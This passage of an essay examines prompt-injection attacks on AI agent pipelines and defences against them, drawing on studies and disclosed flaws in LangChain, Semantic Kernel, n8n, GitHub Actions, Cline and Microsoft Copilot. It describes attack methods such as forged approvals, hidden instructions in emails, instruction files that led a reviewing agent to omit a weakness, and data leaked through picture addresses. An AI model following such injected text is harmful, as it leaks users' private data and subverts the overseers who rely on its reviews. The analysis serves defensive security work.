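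In one attack, the researchers replaced the Validator with a compromised routine that approved everything. Without further checks, the Executor carried out every unsafe task. The Supervisor's fixed order of steps did not prevent this, because the forged approval came at the same step as a real one would have.

The researchers then required the Executor to check both a signed, single-use token tied to the task and a separate policy on which actions were permitted. The compromised Validator still approved every unsafe task, but the Executor carried out none. The attacker in this test had the secret key for signing tokens, so the researchers also tried each check alone. The token alone stopped none of the unsafe tasks, because the attacker could sign a valid one and a signature can show who issued an approval but not whether the action was permissible. The policy alone stopped all of them.

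The initial policy copied the labels the researchers used to score the tasks, so the fact that no unsafe task ran showed only that the Executor enforced the policy they gave it. They repeated the test with a handwritten policy that did not use the labels, and again no unsafe task ran. However, the same group wrote the tasks and both policies, and 60 tasks cover far fewer situations than a real business would face.

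A second attack hid a forged approval in a document that the Researcher retrieved. The Validator approved no unsafe tasks, even without the additional checks, but the forged approvals led it to block 49.1% of legitimate tasks in the protected pipeline. The researchers then added an Observer, another language model that removed claims of prior approval from the Validator's input, and the share of legitimate tasks blocked fell to 7.4%. With the Observer in place, the Validator approved about 4% of the unsafe tasks, but the policy stopped them. It seems sensible to me to use a model to reduce false alarms as long as its mistakes can't authorize anything.

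### Giving each agent less authority

A policy at the final step can contain a compromised agent, but the agent may still have far more authority than its job requires. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) uses Hardy's capabilities to limit that authority. When a user starts a task, trusted code issues a capability that records who may use it and for what purpose. It also records which kinds of data the holder may handle, which operations it may perform, where it may send the data and how many times it may pass the authority on. An agent that delegates part of the task can issue a narrower capability but never a broader one. Revoking a capability also revokes every capability derived from it.

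Suppose a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and the main agent delegates the formatting to a worker. One clause in the contract is an instruction to send the text to an outside website. The worker may try to follow it, but its capability permits it to send text only to the user, so a monitor outside the model refuses the transfer. In the refund pipeline, the model that writes the staff summary could have permission to read the email and write the summary, but no access to the refund tool.

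Tran-Truong and colleagues gave two small open models 45 tasks with planted injections. One model proposed the attacker's action in 42 tasks and the other in 44, and the monitor blocked every attempt. They acknowledge that any correct implementation would do the same, since each attack involved an action the capability didn't include. In a harder test with longer conversations, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked workflows (84.4%) without the monitor and in 9 (20%) with it. All 45 of the corresponding legitimate workflows still finished with the monitor on.

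All nine leaks came from a code-review task in which the agent was supposed to post comments on a page that outsiders could read. The agent put confidential information in a permitted comment. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that this kind of monitor can't prevent such a leak. Let x stand for the holder, purpose, data labels, operation and destination of an action, and m for the message itself. A monitor that ignores the content of messages makes the same decision d for any two of them:

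d(x, m) = d(x, m′)

If a program that doesn't read message content permits a harmless comment m on a public page, it must also permit a comment m′ that contains the secret. The same reasoning applied to refund calls A and D, with the missing kettle in place of the message. A filter that reads the content can tell the messages apart, but the one the researchers tried blocked four of five legitimate transmissions because they also contained protected information.

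When attacks stayed within granted authority, DelegateGuard and a simple list of permitted destinations each leaked in 3 of 26 attempts. Capabilities gave DelegateGuard an advantage against other attacks. It blocked five attempts to continue after the user had cancelled the task and five attempts to send the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination, while the simple list allowed all ten.

Security still depends on what the first capability allows. When the researchers added one outside website to it for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, even though the monitor worked exactly as before. Tymshare's engineers made much the same mistake when they let the compiler write to a whole directory because it needed to write to one file there.

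### Are the checks worth their cost?

Developers may object that someone has to write all these policies, that the rules may contain mistakes, and that strict ones will block useful work. Running the checks, however, adds almost no delay. Dantuluri and Sundi measured about 2.6 millionths of a second per decision in their own system, far less than a language model takes to respond.

This problem is most serious for a general assistant that may handle email one minute and bank transfers the next. *Trident* (2026), which presents a security design for such agents, gives the example of a user who asks the agent to do whatever a caterer's email requests. A policy written before the agent reads the email is "either too wide or too narrow", since nobody yet knows whom to pay. Fixing the whole plan in advance would block an injected payment but also prevent the agent from finishing the task. *Trident*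 instead proposes a partly completed rule that permits one payment, up to a limit, to an account that the system must take from the company's own list of vendors. The email can still influence which listed vendor receives the money, but it can't introduce a new account.

Policies also transfer badly between kinds of work. *ActGov* (2026) reports that an agent completed 76.7% of the tasks in one benchmark without any defence, 60.0% with a policy developed for those tasks, and 10.0% with a policy developed for a different benchmark. No attack succeeded under the last policy, but the agent completed too few tasks to be of much use.

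Language models can now write many of the rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that translates written instructions into Cedar policies, which cover substantially more of the source document than earlier hand-coded rules did. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) reports that generating rules for a single task costs between $0.002 and $0.038.

The best evidence on how much work security policies stop agents from completing comes from Google. In *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a new policy for each request. If a user asks the agent to refund the person who sent money last week, the policy requires the agent to look up the transactions first, then permits a payment only to a sender and for an amount listed there. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 short office, travel and banking tasks, agents under these policies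 completed between one and five fewer tasks than agents without them, depending on the model. *Sapien* also examined whether an attacker with complete control of the agent could reach their goal without breaking the policy. In 93% to 95% of cases, the attacker could not. On longer tasks, with attacks designed to misuse the tools that each task needed, the figure was 62% to 85%.

The main drawback was that tasks took longer. The average AgentDojo task took 66 to 144 seconds with a policy and 12 to 62 seconds without one, mostly because the model had to write the policy first. Most of the attacks that remained possible depended on meaning, such as whether an email faithfully summarised a document, which a fixed rule can't check.

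Mellafe Zuvic would forbid this approach because an injection could corrupt the policy along with the call. Tiffany and colleagues avoid that by showing the policy-writing model only the user's request and the tool descriptions. I think this separation resolves the injection problem, at least when the request doesn't leave decisions to an outsider's document, but it doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested a model that wrote access rules in a single attempt. In 62.5% of the policies that should have denied something, the denial was wrong, and some of these rules ran without errors but blocked nothing. Where access was supposed to depend on ownership, the model left out that condition 60% of the time. For the shop, this would mean a refund rule that doesn't check who bought the kettle.

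The shop's problem is much easier than a general assistant's. Its refund tool has one purpose and a few arguments, and the order database already contains the price and the account used to pay. A developer can write the rules once, and a colleague can read them in an afternoon. If the rules refuse a refund by mistake, a member of staff spends a few minutes on the case. The objection therefore doesn't justify leaving out the checks.

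Sending every refund without a warehouse scan to staff for approval would stop call D, but people who approve requests all day stop reading them carefully. *Trident* tries to keep approvals meaningful by showing staff the exact call, with any untrusted text quoted and labelled, and by letting each approval cover that call only once. The shop might reasonably pay claims under £10 without a scan, accept some fraud on those, and have staff review larger claims, such as those for the £80 kettles.

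## When the orchestrator's own code parses content as structure

The immunity argument's second premise is that the orchestrator's own code treats content only as data. That seems safe for a program that only copies an email from one field to another, but few orchestrators are that simple. The refund pipeline receives an email as a stream of bytes and has to find where the headers end and the message begins. It has to split the model's reply into an order number, an account and an amount. If a case waits overnight for a member of staff, the orchestrator saves it to disk, reloads it in the morning, and has to identify each part again.

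Each of these jobs relies on markers, such as commas, brackets, line breaks or reserved words, to separate pieces of content or give their type. The markers are usually in the same stream as the content. Suppose the shop stores each case as one line, with the order number first, then the status, then the customer's comment. If a comment contains a line break followed by more text in the same format, the orchestrator will read that text back as a second record, exactly as it reads its own.

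Engineers call this arrangement in-band signalling. *LangSec revisited* (Poll, 2018) traces attacks on it to the "phone phreaks" of the 1950s. Telephone networks sent their control tones down the same line as callers' voices, so a caller with a device that made the right tones could operate the network's switches.

### Input as a language

Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, is research on why programs mishandle input. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) sets out its main ideas. In formal language theory, a language is a set of strings, so the inputs a program should accept form a language. The code that handles input should work as a recogniser for that language, accepting every string in it, rejecting all others, and always reaching an answer. "80.00" belongs to the language of refund amounts, while "-80.00" and "NaN", the two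 values that passed simple price checks, don't.

An input that gets past a faulty recogniser can put the program into states its designers didn't plan for. Sassaman and colleagues describe an exploit as a program written as input, which runs on the target's own flaws and features. On this account, ordinary code can execute an outsider's instructions without understanding them.

Some languages are much harder to recognise than others. A program with a small, fixed memory can recognise refund amounts by reading one character at a time. Nested data, such as lists inside lists, requires memory that grows with the depth of nesting. Some languages are so expressive that no program can decide for every input whether it is valid, so no amount of testing or patching will produce a complete check for a format of that kind.

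Sassaman and colleagues draw two design principles from this. A designer should keep each input language as simple as the job allows, because any extra computing power is available to attackers too. And components that exchange messages must interpret them identically. If E is the code that encodes a message M and D is the code that decodes it, then the following must hold for every M:

D(E(M)) = M

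An attacker who finds an M for which this fails can make the receiver act on something the sender never meant. When an orchestrator saves its state and later reloads it, the orchestrator is both the sender and the receiver.

*The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, describes two kinds of input-handling bugs that apply here. The first is insufficient recognition, where the input check is too weak to guarantee what the rest of the program assumes about the input. The second is a parser differential, where two components interpret the same input differently.

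Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues give an example of each in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*. Web browsers use certificates to confirm that a site is genuine, and researchers found certificates that some software read as an attacker's and some browsers read as a bank's. In digital radio, a short marker announces the start of each transmission. If noise damages the marker, nearby receivers may find a second marker inside the message and treat what follows as a new transmission. Someone who controls only the content of a message can therefore inject transmissions without owning a radio.

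The article's boldest claim is that a system whose inputs "cannot be simply parsed cannot in practice be made secure." This claim rests on theory and examples, not on measurements of how often complex formats lead to break-ins. A program can accept only a simple subset of a complex language, as Sassaman and colleagues recommend for database queries. They acknowledge that even a system with a perfect parser may be exploitable through flaws in its other parts.

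### LangChain: saved text that came back as an object

LangChain, one of the frameworks that Mellafe Zuvic audited, had a parsing flaw (CVE-2025-68664) separate from its lack of per-call authorization. The security company Cyata (2025) reported the flaw to LangChain's developers on 4 December 2025, and they published a fix within three weeks.

LangChain often converts its data into text, for example to save a conversation or stream a log, and later converts the text back. Some of this data consists of objects, which combine values with code that acts on them. LangChain marks each saved object with a reserved key. When the loading code finds that key in a set of named values, it builds the object that the values describe.

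The saving code should have altered, or "escaped", any ordinary data that contained the same key. It didn't, so M went in as ordinary data and D(E(M)) came out as a live object. Cyata estimates that the omission lasted two and a half years, and suggests that reviewers missed it because they were looking for bad code in the loader rather than missing code in the saver.

The loader let an attacker create only objects from approved packages, but some of these sent a network request as soon as the loader created them. By default, the loader could also fill in secrets from the server's environment settings, where applications often keep passwords and access keys. Cyata found that an attacker could combine the two to make LangChain send a secret to an outside server. Some approved objects could also run code if the application used them later, but Cyata found no way to run code through loading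 alone.

The maintainers' advisory, GitHub's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025), lists 12 ways an application could be vulnerable, including through ordinary features such as message history and caches. Most commonly, a prompt injection influences the extra fields accompanying a model's reply. The model only has to produce text that the orchestrator later saves and reloads, so a monitor that checks tool calls would miss the attack. An application that saved a user's own data in such a field was vulnerable even without a prompt injection.

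The fix escapes ordinary data that contains the reserved key. LangChain's developers also shortened the default list of approved objects, stopped the loader from reading secrets unless a programmer asks for them, and blocked the templates that can run code. Cyata's report also led to an advisory for LangChain's JavaScript version, which had a similar flaw.

### Semantic Kernel: a city name evaluated as code

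In May 2026 Microsoft described two vulnerabilities in Semantic Kernel, its framework for building agents. Both required a prompt injection, and Microsoft had fixed both before publishing the details.

Microsoft's researchers demonstrated the first, CVE-2026-26030, with an agent that finds hotels. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls a search tool with "Paris" as the city. Semantic Kernel inserted that value into the text of a Python expression and ran it to filter the hotels. A value with suitable punctuation could end the city name early, and Python would treat the rest as code.

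The framework's developers had foreseen this danger and written a validator that accepted only one form of expression and rejected any containing a name from a list of dangerous ones. The framework also ran the expression without Python's usual built-in functions. The researchers got past these defenses, partly by using names that weren't on the list, and used a single prompt to start a program on the computer running the agent. The corrected version instead lists the operations and functions an expression may use and rejects almost everything else.

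By LangSec's first principle, the original design was already flawed before anyone wrote the validator. Finding hotels in Paris only requires checking whether two pieces of text are equal. Semantic Kernel used a full programming language for that check, so the validator had to block most of the language.

The second vulnerability, CVE-2026-25592, involved a feature that runs an agent's code in an isolated cloud environment, or sandbox. A helper function copied files from the sandbox to the computer running the agent. A label mistakenly made the function available to the model as a tool, and the function didn't check where it was writing. An attacker could use injected instructions to create a harmful file in the sandbox and copy it to a folder whose contents run at the next sign-in. Microsoft removed the label and added a check on file locations for when programmers call the function themselves.

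This second case is better evidence against the first premise than against the second. The function received a file location and used it as one, much as Tymshare's compiler did with the name BILL. It had authority to write to the host computer, and the model, influenced by an outsider, determined where. The harmful file ran only because the operating system later started it.

Microsoft attributes the fault to the framework and its tools, since the model was working as intended when it turned language into tool calls. It advises developers to treat any tool argument the model can influence as if an attacker had written it.

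### n8n: a form that trusted a label

A language model played some part in most of these attacks, so a defender of fixed code could still blame the model. The workflow platform n8n is a better test of fixed code. Its users connect steps called nodes into a fixed sequence, for example to receive a form, store an attachment and send a reply. Some nodes use language models, but *Ni8mare* (Attias, 2026) describes a flaw in the ordinary code that receives a form.

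A web request carries a label, the content type, in which the sender declares how the rest of the request is encoded. n8n used this label to choose between two parsers. For file uploads, the first parser saved the file under a random name in a temporary folder and recorded the file's location in a particular field. For other requests, the second parser decoded what the sender had written and stored the result, including any field the sender had given that same name.

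n8n's chat feature confirmed that a request was a file upload before it read the recorded location. The form feature didn't. An outsider could therefore declare a different content type and supply a false record that pointed to a file already on the server. n8n would copy that file and pass it to the next step as though the visitor had uploaded it.

An attacker could exploit this flaw, CVE-2026-21858, without an account or prompt injection. The parser processed the request according to its declared type, and the form code read its usual field. The attack worked because the form code assumed that only the upload parser could fill that field. Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of complete mediation covers this mistake, because n8n had the necessary check on one route but not on another.

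To show the consequences, Attias built a company knowledge base where staff upload documents through a form and ask about them in a chat window. Attias used the form to load n8n's own user database and secret signing key, retrieved their contents through the chat, and used them to forge an administrator's login. Attias then ran commands on the server through an ordinary n8n node. The chat made the stolen text easy to retrieve, but any workflow that returned an uploaded file to its sender would have worked.

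n8n released a corrected version on 18 November 2025, nine days after Attias reported the problem, and Attias published the details on 7 January 2026. Attias estimated that the flaw affected 100,000 servers, while Censys, which scans the internet, found 26,512 exposed hosts running older versions. Neither figure shows how many had a suitable form and a way to return the file, so the number an attacker could really have taken over was probably lower.

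Censys knew of no confirmed large-scale exploitation when the flaw became public. EIP's exploit database entry, *CVE-2026-21858*, has since reported attacks in the wild, citing the security firm VulnCheck.

### n8n's expressions and the fixes that failed

A second group of n8n flaws shows how hard it can be to repair code that evaluates a powerful language. Workflow builders can write expressions in a node's settings. These are short pieces of JavaScript that might, for example, insert a customer's name into a reply. n8n runs them in a sandbox meant to keep them away from the rest of the server.

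*CVE-2025-68613*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, reports that this isolation was inadequate. A logged-in user could write an expression that ran any code with n8n's privileges. n8n added safeguards in December 2025.

Researchers soon got around them. The Hacker News reports that the maintainers credited as many as 10 people with finding the next flaw, CVE-2026-25049. Fatih Çelik, who had reported the original flaw, said the two "could be considered the same vulnerability" because the second bypassed the first fix. n8n's programmers had declared a certain value as a string in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript that checks types when a program is compiled but not while it runs. The safeguard relied on that declaration, so an expression could bypass it by supplying another type of value at run time.

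These two flaws alone are weak evidence that routed content can subvert an orchestrator, because the attacker needed permission to create or edit workflows, which a customer filling in a form doesn't have. n8n is designed to let users with that permission write expressions.

*Zero Click Unauthenticated RCE in n8n* (Cohen, March 2026) showed how a visitor's text could reach the same machinery. Suppose a contact form asks for a name, and its next page displays "Thank you, Alice!" n8n processed that page twice. The first pass inserted the name, and the second evaluated any expressions in the resulting page, including one that a visitor had typed in place of a name. The attack required no account and involved no language model.

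This flaw, CVE-2026-27493, let the visitor run an expression inside the sandbox. A separate one, CVE-2026-27577, let the expression escape it. Before running an expression, n8n's compiler replaces dangerous names with safe ones. Its rules covered more than 130 kinds of surrounding code but missed one. n8n had shipped nine security fixes in January, but all of them acted after this step.

n8n cured the form flaw by deleting the second pass. Cohen stresses that repairing the sandbox alone would have left outsiders able to run expressions and read data from the workflow, and that any future escape would have given them the server again.

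Cohen found over 50,000 public forms that might have been vulnerable. The maintainers' description, in GitLab's *CVE-2026-27493* (2026), suggests that many were not, because a form was vulnerable only if one of its fields displayed a value supplied by the visitor and that field's setting began with the character that marks an expression.

Attackers have used the oldest flaw in this group, CVE-2025-68613. *Zerobot Malware Targets n8n Automation Platform* (Lefton, 2026) reports that decoy servers run by the internet company Akamai recorded attempts to exploit it from mid-January 2026. The attempts came from a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, that usually spreads through routers and cameras. Decoy records don't show how many real businesses attackers broke into. In March the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit.

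### Forged markers in a model's conversation

An orchestrator also writes structured text when it prepares a model's input, using markers to show where the developer's instructions, the user's request and each tool's reply begin. If a web page contains text that resembles those markers, the model may treat part of the page as a new request from the user.

*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng, Xiao and colleagues, February 2026) reports 70 vulnerabilities found by testing forged markers on 942 commercial agents. Their consequences ranged from leaked private data to commands run on the agent's computer. On the AgentDojo benchmark, forged markers succeeded in 79.76% of attempts on average, compared with 39.86% for injections in plain language. The models included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are now old.

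This resembles LangChain's missing escape, but an experiment by Deng and colleagues suggests that escaping the markers would achieve little. They took attacks that had succeeded against a small open model and broke up the markers so that the software no longer recognised them as special. The model still produced the attacker's tool call with a probability of 99.99%. When they removed the brackets that made the markers look like tags, the probability fell to 0.05%, so the model was responding to the general appearance of a tag. On GPT-4.1, a filter that removed tags from tool replies lowered the attack's success rate on office tasks only from 75.97% to 74.03%.

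The orchestrator's code is partly at fault because it puts instructions and outside content in one stream, but the misreading happens in the model. These results are therefore weaker evidence against the second premise than the n8n form flaws, which would have been exploitable on a server with no model.

### Are these just ordinary bugs?

The disclosed flaws differ in what an attacker needed and in whether anyone is known to have used them.

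| Flaw | What the attacker needed | Prompt injection | Evidence of use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LangChain, CVE-2025-68664 | Text in a field that the application saves and reloads | Commonest route, but not required | Researcher's demonstration |
| Semantic Kernel, CVE-2026-26030 | Influence over a search value | Required | Researchers' demonstration |
| Semantic Kernel, CVE-2026-25592 | Influence over a file location | Required | Researchers' demonstration |
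| n8n, CVE-2026-21858 | A form, and a workflow that returns the file | Not required | Reported attacks |
| n8n, CVE-2025-68613 | A login with permission to edit workflows | Not required | Attempts on decoys, and a place in CISA's catalogue |
| n8n, CVE-2026-25049 | A login with permission to edit workflows | Not required | Researchers' demonstrations |
| n8n, CVE-2026-27493 | A public form that displays what the visitor typed | Not required | Researchers' demonstration |

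A defender of deterministic orchestrators can fairly object that these are ordinary programming errors. Determinism caused none of them, and the developers fixed them all. Replacing the deterministic code with a language model wouldn't have helped, because the system would still need code to parse requests and save its state, and instructions in the content could then manipulate the model as well.

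All of that is true, but the immunity argument is the broader claim that content stays data because the orchestrator contains no language model. The two n8n form flaws are counterexamples, since ordinary code with no model in it gave an outsider's text a power that the programmers never intended. If anything, the fact that the bugs are ordinary makes this more worrying, because n8n and LangChain are popular products that many people have examined. Bratus, Darley and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond Planted Bugs in "Trusting Trust"*, warned that programmers can't trust even their own code if it receives arbitrary input from the internet.

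The cases can't show how common such flaws are, because researchers publish the bugs they find and rarely write about orchestrators in which they found none. Estimating that would require counting flaws across whole code bases.

"Patchable" also covers two kinds of repair. Some patches left a powerful language in place and tried to block its harmful uses. Semantic Kernel's original validator and n8n's early sandbox fixes both failed this way, and Cohen reported a way around one n8n patch the day after its release. LangSec gives a reason to expect such failures: no program can determine what every possible piece of JavaScript or Python will do when it runs, so a filter must either refuse some harmless expressions or risk letting a harmful one through. Sassaman and colleagues point out a similar problem with putting a separate filter in front of a weak parser, since the filter has to interpret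 every input exactly as the parser does.

Other repairs stopped the code from interpreting the content. n8n deleted its second pass, and LangChain now marks ordinary data so that the loader doesn't treat it as an object. If the programmers did this correctly, rewording the attack won't make it work again. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection in the same way. The objection is therefore partly right, since a careful team can make the second premise true of a particular orchestrator. To do so, the team has to make such repairs and check every place where its code reads, saves or reloads content.

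Poll recommends that programmers stop using plain strings for everything. A string might hold a name, a file location or a piece of code, and its type doesn't show which, or whether anyone has checked it. If the programmer gives each kind of data its own type, the compiler can reject a program that puts a customer's name where code belongs. Types can also separate trusted from untrusted text.

The shop can apply much of this with little effort. An order number contains only digits, an amount has digits, a point and two more digits, and an account number has a fixed format. A short recogniser can check all three before any other code uses them, and send every failure to a member of staff. The orchestrator can keep the values in separate database fields and save its state in a format that can't describe objects. The summary of the customer's complaint is harder to check, because people describe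 broken kettles in too many ways for a narrow format. The orchestrator can store that text and pass it on without evaluating it, but the staff member's browser still has to parse the page that contains it.

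## When a later program executes the content passed to it

A browser receives a web page as text, then displays some of it, runs some of it as code, and uses some of it as addresses for fetching pictures and other files. If the summary of a customer's email reaches the staff page in a form that the browser reads as code, the browser will run it, even if the orchestrator copied every character exactly. The immunity argument's third premise, that every program receiving the content also treats it only as data, therefore depends on software that the orchestrator's developers may not have written.

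Text that is harmless in one program can act as an instruction in another. The surname O'Brien causes no trouble in an address book, but if a programmer builds a database query by pasting the name between single quotation marks, the apostrophe ends the name early and the database treats "Brien" as part of the command. A shell, the program that runs typed commands, also gives special meaning to quotation marks and other punctuation. Security engineers use the term "sink" for a point where data has a powerful effect, such as a shell, a database query or a payment.

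### Workflows on GitHub

GitHub is a website where programmers keep a project's source code in a repository. On a public project, anyone with an account can usually open an issue, which reports a problem, or a pull request, which proposes a change to the code. The project's maintainers can automate their response with GitHub Actions by writing a workflow, a file that lists the steps to run when an event occurs, such as someone opening an issue. Each step runs either a shell command or an action, which is a ready-made component that somebody has published. Steps can pass their results to later steps, and the workflow runs with the permissions and passwords the maintainers gave it.

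GitHub Actions is a deterministic orchestrator because it only follows the steps in a workflow file. The commands in that file can contain placeholders, which GitHub replaces with details of the triggering event before the shell reads the command. If a placeholder stands for an issue's title, text written by a stranger can become part of the command.

Somebody tried to exploit this on a large scale in September 2026. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises findings by the security company Radware. At least 83 issues, pull requests and comments containing hidden commands appeared in 61 public repositories, most of them within 43 minutes. The commands could run only where a workflow pasted the text straight into shell code. Radware found evidence that this happened in two cases, but couldn't tell whether the commands had altered any code. The attack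 didn't depend on a language model.

### From an issue to a prompt to a script

Many workflows now include a language model, for example to sort issues or review proposed changes. Wang, Hou and colleagues named the resulting flaw "agentic workflow injection" in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (May 2026). In such an injection, an outsider's text enters the model's prompt and, through the model, influences what the workflow does.

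They first examined 1,033 actions whose developers advertise them as AI-assisted or that turned up in searches for such tools. Of these, 453 accept a prompt and 371 make a model's output available to later steps. Only 21 have a setting that restricts who can trigger them.

A workflow in the repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, illustrates both patterns that the researchers describe. When someone opened an issue, the workflow put its title and description into a prompt that asked Codex to choose suitable labels. A later script applied them. In the prompt-to-agent pattern, outside text reaches a model that has tools, and injected instructions may lead the model to misuse them. In the prompt-to-script pattern, a later script acts on the model's answer, so an attacker can do harm even if the model has no tools.

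To find such flaws, Wang and colleagues built a program that performs taint analysis, which tracks how far an outsider's influence can spread. It reads the workflow file without running it, and proceeds as follows:

1. It marks as tainted every value that an outsider can write, such as an issue's title. These values are the sources.
2. Whenever the workflow copies a tainted value into another field, it marks that field as tainted too.
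3. When a tainted value enters a model's prompt, it marks the model's output as tainted.
4. It reports a possible flaw if a tainted value reaches a sink. The sinks are the prompts of models that have tools, and the later commands that can change something.
5. It drops the report if a check in the workflow or the action stops outsiders from starting that step. An instruction telling the model to ignore injections doesn't count as a check.

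The third rule, which matters most, assumes that a tainted prompt can influence any part of the model's output. Ordinary taint analysis tracks copied text, but a model can follow an issue's instructions without copying its text. Without the rule, the researchers' program found only 103 of the 496 flaws it had otherwise identified correctly, and none of the prompt-to-script ones.

The program analysed 13,392 workflows and reported 519 flaws. The researchers read each case and judged 496 of them exploitable. Of these, 419 followed the prompt-to-script pattern and 103 followed the prompt-to-agent pattern, with 26 following both. The researchers didn't attack other people's repositories to confirm this, and some of the workflows may rarely run. By the time the researchers published, maintainers had responded to 26 of the reports and had accepted or fixed 24.

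One of the flawed workflows was a template that GitHub published for other projects to copy. It asked a model to summarise each new issue and then pasted the summary into a shell command that posted it as a comment. A quotation mark in the summary could end the text early, so the shell would read the rest as a command. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026 by passing the summary in a variable, which the shell doesn't read as code, but 93 of the reported workflows still used the old version. The shop's orchestrator does almost the same job when it summarises a customer's email for the staff page.

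Not all 419 prompt-to-script flaws count against the third premise. In an example workflow published by Google, a script checked that the model had chosen permitted labels, but didn't check that the issue number belonged to an issue the model had been asked about, so an injection could change the labels on someone else's issue. The script treated the number purely as data, but its rule allowed too much, which is a failure of the first premise. The study's count of effects gives a rough idea of the mix. Of the 496 flaws, 307 could lead to a shell command or a tool running, 391 could change something on GitHub, and many could do both.

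### GitInject's live tests

Reading workflow files can't establish whether an attack would work on GitHub's real machines, so Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (*GitInject*, 2026) ran workflows in temporary repositories that they owned. For each test, their program created a repository, installed a workflow, submitted a pull request or issue containing the attack, and inspected the result before deleting everything. They tried 11 attacks on five workflows built around agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, with five runs of each. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack.

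The most effective attacks used files that coding agents read for a project's own instructions, such as its style rules. The researchers added one of these files to a pull request. Before anyone had approved the request, the workflow copied the proposed version of the project onto the machine, and the agent loaded the file as though the project's owners had written it. The copying step worked correctly, and the harm came from how the agent interpreted a file with that name.

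In one test, the pull request also contained a security module with a subtle weakness, and according to the instruction file, another team was responsible for checking that kind of code. Claude, Anthropic's model, left the weakness out of its review but reported it when the file was absent.

Seven of the nine models tested followed both attacks that arrived in an instruction file. In the main comparison, six of the nine resisted every attack that arrived in the text of a pull request or issue. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 also resisted the instruction-file attacks, but newer models have since replaced them. Isbarov and colleagues caution that an attack that fails five times in a row could still have a success rate as high as 43%. They also changed the trigger of Google's workflow to let it use secret keys when an outsider contributed, so the theft of Google's key happened in a modified version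 of the published workflow.

The researchers ran the same attacks through three simulators to test whether they predicted the real results. Of 69 combinations of attack, model and task, 14 succeeded on real machines. The simulator based on AgentDojo missed 10 of those 14 and predicted success for eight attacks that actually failed. The other two missed all 14. The simulators lacked details such as an access token that a standard GitHub step leaves on the disk, where the agent can read it. Whether a piece of text does harm can depend on such details, which are separate from both the text and the orchestrator's logic.

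In a test of defences, configuring that step not to save its token cut the number of successful attacks from nine to six, and all five ordinary review tasks still worked. When the researchers also restricted the agent's tools and removed the kinds of text files that can hold instructions, only two attacks succeeded, but one ordinary task failed. Limiting automated reviews to people on a trusted list stopped the last two attacks but made a second ordinary task fail.

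### The Cline release

Researchers ran all of those attacks on their own repositories. Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent, suffered a real compromise in February 2026. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), its maintainers had added a workflow in December 2025 that used Claude to sort new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the workflow by opening an issue, and the model could run shell commands.

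The workflow had no permission to change Cline's code or publish a release, but it shared a cache with a nightly workflow that held the publishing credentials. The cache only stored files and returned them on later runs to save time. An attacker who took control of the first workflow could leave altered files in the cache, and the nightly workflow would restore and run them.

The researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January, but Cline did nothing until he published *Clinejection* on 9 February. The maintainers removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing their credentials, but they deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes Cline's command-line tool. On 17 February somebody used the still-active token to publish an unauthorised version of the tool, which also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program. It stayed available for about eight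 hours. Cline's code editor extensions were not affected (The Hacker News, 2026).

Cline says the issue-sorting workflow exposed its credentials, but doesn't explain how the person who published the release obtained the token. The company has since removed its AI-powered sorting workflows, stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a particular workflow run. It concluded that giving a model shell access while it reads untrusted input is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access."

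In *GitLost*, Levi demonstrated a similar flaw in GitHub's own Agentic Workflows product. An issue in an organisation's public repository could lead the agent to reveal data from the organisation's private repositories.

### EchoLeak and the picture that carried data

A receiver can also cause harm by fetching something. When a browser loads a picture, it sends the picture's address to a server, which can record it. Anyone who can insert private information into the address can therefore send that information to the server's owner, even if the server doesn't supply a picture.

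EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) used this behaviour against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's work emails and files. The security company Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how it worked. An outsider sent an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, and the instructions led the model to write an answer that included a picture whose address contained private data. The program displaying the answer fetched the picture automatically, without the employee clicking on anything.

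Two pieces of ordinary code should have prevented this. Copilot's service removed outside links from answers, but it recognised only one of the two notations that the display program accepted, a parser differential of the kind Momot and colleagues describe. The browser also had a list of approved sites for loading pictures. One approved site was a Microsoft service that fetched content from other addresses on request, so it fetched the attacker's picture for the browser. That service was a confused deputy like Tymshare's compiler, because it was on the browser's approved list but an outsider chose the address it fetched from.

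Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published its findings in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers, according to the paper, so EchoLeak was a demonstration on a live product.

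*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw of the same type in Copilot, which let an attacker hide private data in a link but relied on the user to click it. Microsoft fixed it in July 2024. Amazon dealt with a similar problem in its Q for Business assistant by no longer displaying links. This is much simpler than recognising every harmful link, and an attacker can't get around it by writing the link in a notation that a filter would miss.

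Protecting the display doesn't help when the agent itself can visit websites. A flaw called ShadowLeak let an email direct ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to send private data from a user's inbox to an outside address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might leave no trace in the user's browser or company network. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

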